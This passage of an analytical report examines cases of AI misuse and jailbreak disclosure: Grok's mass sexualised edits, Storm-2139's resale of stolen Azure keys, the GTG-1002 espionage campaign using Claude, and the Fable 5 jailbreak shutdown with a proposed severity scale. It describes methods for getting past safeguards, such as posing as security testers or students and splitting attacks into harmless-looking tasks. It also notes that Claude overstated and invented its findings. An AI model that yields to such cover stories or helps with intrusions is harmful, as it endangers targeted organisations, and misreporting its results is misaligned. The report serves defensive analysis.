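| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January, not a random sample | People in minimal clothing | 53 percent | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 percent | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 drawn at random from 4.6 million, 29 December to 8 or 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65 percent | 3.0 million in 11 days |

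All three used AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand, and Conger and colleagues checked a selection.

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000, a share with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, but chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

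The definition is a bigger source of uncertainty. The Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some of the images may have shown invented people, or people who had asked for the change. Three million is therefore too high, by an unknown amount, as a count of people undressed without their consent. Even the lower estimate of 1.8 million far exceeds earlier collections. Conger and colleagues compared it with the 43,000 videos on one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes at its peak in 2023.

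About 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's data, for sexual and other purposes. Only 6 percent of the images showed public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan board where people request such images, describes a similar move away from famous victims.

### What set off the surge

Users in January made the same plain request that had worked in May. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) noted that programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years, but mostly on niche websites or Telegram channels, and that they usually took some effort or money to use. X gave all its users the same ability for free.

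The new feature does not seem to have caused the surge by itself. It was available on only the last two of the nine days before Musk's post. Even if all 311,762 images from those nine days had been made on the last two, the rate would have been about 156,000 a day, less than a third of the average after the post. Musk's post and the publicity around it probably explain much of the difference, but New Year's Eve may also have contributed, and new features normally take a few days to catch on.

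The requests also showed other users what to do, since anyone reading a thread could see the wording and the picture it produced. More than 95 percent of the messages to Grok that Bouchaud collected were replies to other posts, nearly always somebody else's. Reuters counted 102 attempts in a ten-minute period on 2 January to have Grok put people in bikinis. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told the agency that when she protested about the images of her, copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones.

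The misuse had been public since May, and X's editing feature had much the same effect on it as the attack script had in the phf case.

### Restrictions, and ways around them

On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images generated. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

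| Interval | Designer | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| First dated warning to mass use | 54 days, from Jones's internal report | 239 days, from Maiberg's article |
| Later public warning to mass use | 41 days, from Jones's open letter | 139 days, from the letter to regulators |
| Start of the surge to the first restriction | 5 days | 8 days |
| Start of the surge to a broader restriction | None known | 14 days |

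The Designer intervals would be longer if they started with the warnings of October 2023, which came more than three months before the surge but were about propaganda. For Grok, counting from the release of the editing feature instead of Musk's post would add two days to the response time.

Neither of X's measures covered Grok's separate app or website. Futurism (2026) noted that after the first measure, paying users could still undress people and the web version still produced more graphic material for free. Conger and colleagues found that after the second measure, Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Months later, *Wired* reporters searched public links on Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos made without consent, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting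 Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Some users also worked to defeat the safeguards. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Maiberg on a Telegram community he had followed for a couple of years, whose members look for ways around image generators' protections. Members can also use open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion instead, without the developer's filters.

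Governments responded within days. On 2 January French ministers said they had reported X to prosecutors and regulators, and India's IT ministry wrote to the company. Britain, Malaysia and the United States also opened investigations. Fortune (2026) reported that the Brazilian lawmaker Erika Hilton asked federal prosecutors and the data protection authority to act. Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

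X's first restriction came six days after the French announcement. The timing suggests that official pressure mattered, but the media outcry was growing at the same time. The regulators who received the August letter had a chance to act before the surge harmed anyone, but in January the coalition was still asking them to investigate.

### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Arguably, xAI simply allowed what users asked for, in which case there was no jailbreak. Most of these users asked openly and needed no trick. On 2 January Musk posted laughing emojis in response to edited pictures of famous people in bikinis, himself included, and X's first restriction left the feature available to paying customers. There is some evidence that xAI did not intend to allow these images. Grok had begun refusing such requests in May, and *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026)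 reported that at the start of January its account announced that "lapses in safeguards" had occurred. But the account's statements are poor evidence of what xAI intended, because Grok writes posts at users' request. *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that a user had prompted an apology from the same account.

The objection is largely right. The Telegram group using Grok and the 4chan users who evaded Designer's filters were jailbreaking, but most of the people behind the January surge were not. The surge is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a secret technique leaks or how long a determined developer needs to block one.

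The Grok case shows that a misuse can be widely known yet stay small for months, then grow more than tenfold in days because a company has made it easier. A security vendor that watched only for new techniques would have had nothing to report in December. The useful warning sign was a change to the product. xAI knew about the change before anyone else and could have tested it against the requests that had caused trouble in May.

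Comparing lead time with response time is also useful only if the defender wants to respond. X had 239 days' notice and needed only days to impose its restrictions once it decided to. The women in the photographs had strong reason to act on a warning, but they could not add a filter to Grok. Apart from X and xAI, the companies best placed to intervene were Apple and Google, which distributed the Grok app. A coalition of 28 organisations asked them to remove the app from their stores, but neither had done so as of late January.

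## Misuse that the developer saw first: Storm-2139 and the espionage campaign run with Claude

The misuse of Grok in January 2026 was visible to anyone on X, but in two earlier cases the public learned of the misuse only when the company fighting it disclosed it. A network called Storm-2139 sold access to AI services, including one of Microsoft's, with the safeguards bypassed. Microsoft had not made the models that Storm-2139 abused, but it ran the service, so it was in much the same position as a developer. Later, a spying operation used Anthropic's model Claude to break into organisations' computers.

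### Stolen keys, resold with instructions

Companies can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI cloud service, where their programs identify themselves with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. Members of Storm-2139 entered customers' accounts using login details that some customers had left publicly online. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how they then altered what the services could do and resold access, with detailed instructions for making forbidden content. Much of that content was sexual, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* calls this kind of theft LLMjacking, after the abbreviation for large language model.

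Microsoft divided the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users, who made the images. Users did not have to find a key or know how to get past a filter. Nobody has published a reliable count of them. In an email to Microsoft's lawyers, one person claimed that a single proxy, a program that relays requests to the AI service, had more than 3,500 users, but that person was accusing others of theft and may have exaggerated.

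In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website important to the operation, and the filings became public in January 2025. An email sent after that is dated 11 January, so the case probably stayed secret for no more than 41 days. On 27 February Microsoft named four members of the network, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Claims Journal, 2025). Microsoft's announcement doesn't say when the activity started, so the lawsuit shows only that the misuse had begun by December.

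Microsoft had a good reason for secrecy before the seizure, because a public warning would probably have reached members of the network as quickly as anyone else, and they could have moved the website. Once the case was public, members followed it closely, speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, blamed one another and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft also withheld the prompts and images to stop them from circulating further, and the identities of two suspects in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

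Microsoft could still have privately warned the customers whose accounts the network was using. They only needed to know that their key had been stolen, because replacing it would end the thief's access. Microsoft does not say whether it warned them. A security vendor could have given the same warning, possibly before any misuse, because the network had found the login details in public sources. It was much harder for an outsider to discover how the network got past the filters.

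### An espionage campaign with about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code, its tool for programming and other work on a computer. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

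The attackers pretended to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, like the messages in a Crescendo attack. Anthropic wrote that it eventually detected the group because the activity was sustained, but it did not say how long this took.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review.

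It is unclear exactly what the figure of 80 to 90 percent measures. Anthropic based it on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but gave no formula. It put people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20 percent, whereas in the two examples they account for between about 1 and 14 percent of the combined time. Claude evidently did most of the labour, but people made the most important decisions. The attackers also had to check its work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

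During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, about 59 days after it detected the activity.

| | Storm-2139 | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse had begun by | December 2024 | Mid-September 2025 |
| First outsiders known to have heard | The court, in December 2024 | Affected organisations and authorities, during the ten-day investigation |
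| First public notice | January 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Withheld from the public | Prompts, images, and the identities of the celebrities and two suspects | Names of the targets and technical traces of the attackers |

### The dispute over missing technical details

A security vendor's report on an intrusion usually includes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 includes no such indicators. Critics complained that this left defenders with nothing to look for, and some dismissed the report as marketing.

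*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, replies to such criticism. It argues that only model providers can see this kind of misuse, so nobody else would have evidence of it without their reports. It also objects to holding Anthropic and OpenAI to the standards of the top security vendors, because security is not their main business. Forrester agrees with the critics that the reports are partly marketing, but thinks security teams that ignore them would miss useful information.

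Forrester's reply defends publishing the report well, but it is less convincing as a defence of leaving out the indicators. A developer doesn't need to be a security vendor to list the network addresses from which attackers used its service. Google provided indicators with its own misuse report in February 2026, in a free collection for registered users, although it owns Mandiant and had more experience of such work. If only Anthropic can see the evidence, nobody outside the company can check its attribution of the campaign to China or its estimate of how much of the work Claude did.

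Indicators might not have helped as much as the critics assumed. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that honest security testers also use, so searching for those tools would have produced many false alarms. Network addresses would have helped more, but attackers can change them, especially after losing their accounts, so a list would have been more useful in September than in November. Anthropic notified "industry partners" as well as the authorities, so it may have shared such a list privately. Its report does not say what these partners received or when.

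For organisations that were not targeted, the published report was closer to a general alert than a usable warning. Forrester's first suggestion was to use such reports to educate boards and executives, partly to obtain a larger security budget. This may be worthwhile, but it does not provide a filter that organisations can install.

### From copied prompts to cover stories

Google's reports on the misuse of its Gemini model cover many more attackers than these two cases. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Google said in January 2025 that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and that it had not found any of them using novel techniques. The groups mostly used it for ordinary research and programming help. Fortune (2025) reported that attempts to get around the safeguards were less common.

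Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described the attempted jailbreaks as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reported only a "handful" of them. In one case, a state-backed group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added simple programming requests. Gemini supplied routine code but refused the next request. The groups behind these attempts used the same kind of prompts that amateurs had shared on Reddit and Discord. Google could read those prompts too, which may partly explain why they worked so poorly.

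Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, describes some attackers who were having more success with cover stories. A group linked to China asked Gemini for weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The group then claimed to be taking part in a security competition, received useful help, and reused the claim for other parts of its work. An Iranian group posed as a student with a university project. Google closed the accounts and strengthened its classifiers and the model, but noted that the competition questions would have been harmless if a real competitor had asked them.

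Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* from February 2026 describes similar misuse. A Chinese state-backed group posed as a security researcher, and an underground service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own model for criminals. Google found that Xanthorox ran on commercial models, including Gemini. Such services need API keys, and Google reported a thriving black market in stolen ones, so Storm-2139's business was not an isolated case.

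The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing the core security of the most advanced models. This is compatible with the successes Google had reported the previous November, because a believable lie can get a useful answer from a model without any technical advance. Google's later reports focused more on access and speed. According to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026), the September edition described attackers stealing AI accounts and using AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reported that the November edition that followed covered the resale of stolen access. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said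 that attackers were mostly still exploiting known weaknesses in their victims' systems, but much faster.

Google sees only some of the misuse of other developers' models, and an attacker with a better jailbreak might escape its notice. But the reports suggest that few state-backed groups needed an original jailbreak, so a threat feed of new jailbreak prompts would have missed much of what worked for them.

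### How late the public warnings came

In both cases, the public warning came after the first malicious use. For GTG-1002, the delay was at least about 59 days, and longer if the campaign had been running for some time before Anthropic noticed it. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic seems to have known of the misuse before it began, but they had the advantage of discovering it while it was still going on, when they could cut off access.

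The report on GTG-1002 may still have been early relative to mass use. In February 2026 Google wrote that it had seen a tool for creating autonomous agents advertised underground but had no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks. In May, 179 days after Anthropic's report, Google described a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The September edition of Google's report included a credential-theft campaign that could compromise thousands of logins in six hours. Organisations that took Anthropic's November report seriously may have had several months to prepare for other attackers. However, Google could have missed earlier cases, and these examples do not establish mass use.

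### Who could have heard sooner

The organisations that GTG-1002 attacked had the most to gain from a quick warning. Anthropic notified at least some of the roughly 30 within days, but its report does not say how many. A warning was useful even where the intrusion had failed, because the same group could try again by other means. Speed mattered more where the intrusion had succeeded, because Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations.

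Other developers could also have acted on an early report. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude but thought that attackers were probably using other advanced models in similar ways. Knowing the attackers' cover story would not have helped another developer much, because Google published similar ones eight days before Anthropic did, and blocking everyone who claimed to be a security tester would mostly have blocked defenders. Details that identified the attackers' accounts, such as network addresses, payment records and patterns of activity, would have been more useful. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft could have shared the prompts privately with other developers and still kept them out of its public filings.

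Anthropic has not explained why it waited about seven weeks after its investigation to publish. It had little reason to hide the investigation from the attackers, who would have noticed when it closed their accounts. The authorities or the affected organisations may have asked it to wait. Sharing account details with a competitor can also raise privacy and legal problems, even when the accounts belong to suspected spies.

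Companies may also have a commercial incentive to report late. According to Forrester, they design these publications to show that they detected the misuse, intervened, stopped it and added protections against a repeat. A company can show all of this only at the end. If it reported earlier, it would have to admit that the attack was continuing or that it had no good defence yet.

Periodic reports add a further delay. Google published four editions from November 2025 to September 2026, 88 to 120 days apart. In June 2025, Anthropic identified an earlier series of intrusions in which people directed Claude more closely. It included them in a report on 27 August, two to three months later and about 19 days before it detected GTG-1002. These reports are useful for describing trends, but a defender who relied on them for warnings would often be months behind.

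### What outsiders can see

Security vendors have a better chance of finding misuse first when attackers build requests to a model into malicious software. In early June 2025 Google found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection by antivirus products. The program could not yet break into a victim's computer, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Google is both Gemini's developer and a security vendor, but anyone with a copy of the program could have read its requests. Google also found a Russian state-backed group using a similar program against Ukraine. The group's program sent its requests to an open-weight model through another company's service, so the model's developer would probably have had no record of them.

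Developers may also be getting worse at seeing misuse of their own models. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because its activity was sustained, with thousands of requests at its peak and several operations per second. In its May report, Google described attackers using relay programs that combine many accounts, including ones for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. If an attacker spreads the same work over 50 accounts, each shows only a fiftieth of the activity on average. Google suggested that developers look for the network traffic of these relays. But when the accounts are spread across several developers, each company sees only part of the operation, and they would have to share information, perhaps under a standing agreement, to recognise it as one attack.

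## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and in June 2026 Amazon told the US government about it, before any known misuse. A day later, on government orders, Anthropic switched the model off for every user. By contrast, Storm-2139 and GTG-1002 had already misused AI services by the time anyone could warn others.

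### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers checked each conversation for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

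Claims of a jailbreak soon appeared online anyway, including one described in VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to obtain highly dangerous content. Both the claim and the denial could have been true, because talking a model out of a refusal is easier than defeating a separate classifier.

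The most detailed account of what followed is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relied on unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time of the letter.

| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
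| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials about its report |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
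| Friday 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Export controls limit who may receive a technology. This order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, although Axios attributed it to the White House.

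At least five companies other than Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name the companies or describe what they said. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and a source close to Anthropic said the government had not objected.

### What the report showed

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the report look somewhat more serious.

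Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5.

Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this task even though it seemed ordinary. Anthropic explained that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they are less likely to miss harmful ones. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities beyond it.

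The officials' account mainly concerns Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

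Anthropic judged the technique by what it had produced, which weaker models could also produce. The officials seem to have been more concerned about what else Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in the report gave attackers almost nothing new, but it does not rule out that a variation on the technique could have obtained something from Fable 5 that Haiku 4.5 could not provide.

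Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the finding was. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, and CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic's summary. Amazon said that it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

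Amazon's reasons for calling the government are unclear. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the shutdown was against its commercial interest. This makes it more likely that the people who made the call were sincerely worried, although they may have misjudged the danger. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says when Amazon first told Anthropic about the technique, so it is unclear how long Anthropic had before the government stepped in.

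### Eighteen days to a new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and the controls ended 18 days after the letter. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The 99 percent figure applies to the specific technique that Amazon reported. The figure may be lower for reworded versions, as it was with OpenAI's safeguard of November 2023.

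The suspension prevented anyone from using the technique on Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on the repair. But it also cut off access to a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Disruption on that scale was worthwhile only if the officials had good reason to fear severe harm within those few weeks, and the evidence that has become public does not provide one.

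There may have been a less disruptive way to gain time. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have widened the safety margin further until the new classifier was ready. This would have been imperfect, since Amazon's requests had got past the existing classifiers. The letter ruled out this option because it restricted people by nationality, not by what they asked the model to do.

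There is still no sign that many people misused Amazon's technique. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and considered all the reported jailbreaks minor. The safety research group FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and published the results on 29 July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on 1 September and adjusted its safety measures again, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

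This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anyone misusing Amazon's technique would have sent requests that resembled ordinary debugging. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. It could therefore have searched the records from 9 to 12 June for earlier uses of the technique, but *Redeploying Fable 5* does not mention a search. Passing FAR.AI's test also does not prove that a model is safe. Five days after the results were published, FAR.AI's chief executive cited a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

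### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Ordinary software has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of each flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations know what to deal with first. Anthropic began drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had published an early version by 3 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

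The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores, which the draft calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
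| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

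Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak that only an expert in language models can operate would score low on ease of weaponization, even if it gave a novice hacker a great deal of help.

Anthropic describes the last two axes as measures of how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem, so they also give a rough estimate of lead time. The lead time between a warning to the developer and mass use is roughly the time a typical misuser needs to obtain the technique plus the time they need to turn it into a working attack. A high score for discoverability means that the first step is quick, and a high score for ease of weaponization means that the second is quick.

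The estimate leaves out whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. In May 2025 the requests that made Grok undress women would have scored the maximum on both axes, but the surge came 239 days later. High scores mean that mass use could start soon, but they do not indicate when it will.

The scale also has no axis for response time, but a developer may take it into account when reviewing the result. The developer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which it can raise but not lower. Anthropic's listed reasons for raising the level include that a repair will take a long time, that the jailbreak has produced something severe enough to demand action by itself, and that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open problem.

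The total of the four scores doesn't show how soon a developer must respond to a jailbreak. Suppose two jailbreaks have the same total. One helps experts with many kinds of attack but is secret and very hard to use, while the other gives modest help with a few tasks but is on a public forum and works immediately. The developer may have months to deal with the secret jailbreak and no time to deal with the public one, even though the public one would do less damage. A useful warning should therefore include all four scores.

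### Scoring Log4Shell, and Amazon's report

In one of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell. This critical flaw, made public in December 2021, is in Log4j, record-keeping software built into many other programs. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is 0. Under the rules, scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if it is public and very easy to use.

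Anthropic also imagines the same discovery in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so the capability gain is high. The developer could raise the level even if the technique worked on nothing else and scored 0 for breadth, because a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's examples of a result that demands action by itself.

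By this method, the report that took Fable 5 offline would have scored very low. If weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the capability gain was 0 or close to it. Anthropic drew up the scale after the dispute, and the scale supports its side, but it is reasonable to ask what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. The officials' worry about what the technique might achieve next could count only as a reason to raise the level.

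Because the score measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, it falls when other models improve or turn out to have weak safeguards, even though the jailbreak can do as much damage as before. FAR.AI's results show how this could happen. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model for less than $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little to what they have. A low score would then be a reasonable guide to how urgently Anthropic should act, but it wouldn't mean that the danger to the public is low.

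### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a shared framework in November 2026. The framework kept the four axes but renamed three of them. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists the axes as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

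The scoring changed more than the names. The Forum scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 and separates severity from likelihood, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Likelihood presumably covers deployment and discovery, the two factors that affect lead time. If so, the scores would now distinguish a secret jailbreak that could do great damage from a public one that could do little.

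In the Forum's version, capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the final level. Anthropic's draft had only a floor, apart from the rule that a gain of 0 ends the scoring. The ceiling should prevent a jailbreak that offers attackers little from getting a high rating just because it is easy to find and use. But it could also make the final level depend heavily on capability gain, which is probably the hardest of the four factors to judge because the assessor has to know what every other available tool can do.

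The Forum will try the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, so its scores are still provisional. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only jailbreaks related to cybersecurity. Developers share no equivalent scale for jailbreak reports about biological weapons.

### Companies that do not accept jailbreak reports

Amazon could call the White House, but most people who find a jailbreak have fewer options. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws or have no such programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave know the problem first-hand. Barton-Cooper has found several universal jailbreaks,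 and Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. However, FAR.AI might gain work from the changes they propose.

SpaceXAI provides an email address for concerns about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the jailbreak had produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company did acknowledge Adversa AI's data-theft report.

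Google believes a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither option has a place to describe the method. Users receive no acknowledgement after using the feedback button, and the form comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

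They also disagree with Google about repairs, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The record partly supports each side. Anthropic had a classifier ready for Amazon's narrow technique within 18 days, but Google and OpenAI had not fully blocked Crescendo after more than a year. Google's argument is weaker because a report is useful even without a complete repair. A developer can still watch for the technique and close the accounts of people who use it to cause harm.

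The number of reports might be a better argument for Google. A company with a very popular chatbot would probably receive many trivial reports, and somebody would have to read them all. A published severity scale would help, because finders could see beforehand which jailbreaks the company wants to hear about.

Fear of lawsuits may be another reason companies ignore jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. But ignoring a report also leaves a record, because the finder still has the email they sent. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI supported a bill to limit it in April 2026, before retreating under public criticism. However, OpenAI is one of the two companies that do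 accept jailbreak reports, so this is weak evidence that the worry makes companies ignore them.

### Bug bounties that require secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Finders must first be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

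The main reason for secrecy is a good one: if a finder publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, someone else may use it to get help with a weapon. The answers it produces can also be dangerous, even after the jailbreak is blocked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They object to secrecy terms with no end date, which they think protect the developer's reputation more than the public.

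The agreements can also leave other developers with no warning, and so no lead time. Many jailbreaks, such as Inception, work on several companies' models, but a finder who reports one through a bounty programme may not be allowed to tell anyone else, because the terms do not clearly permit it. If a criminal finds the same technique, the other companies' models could be open to it long after the first company has added a protection.

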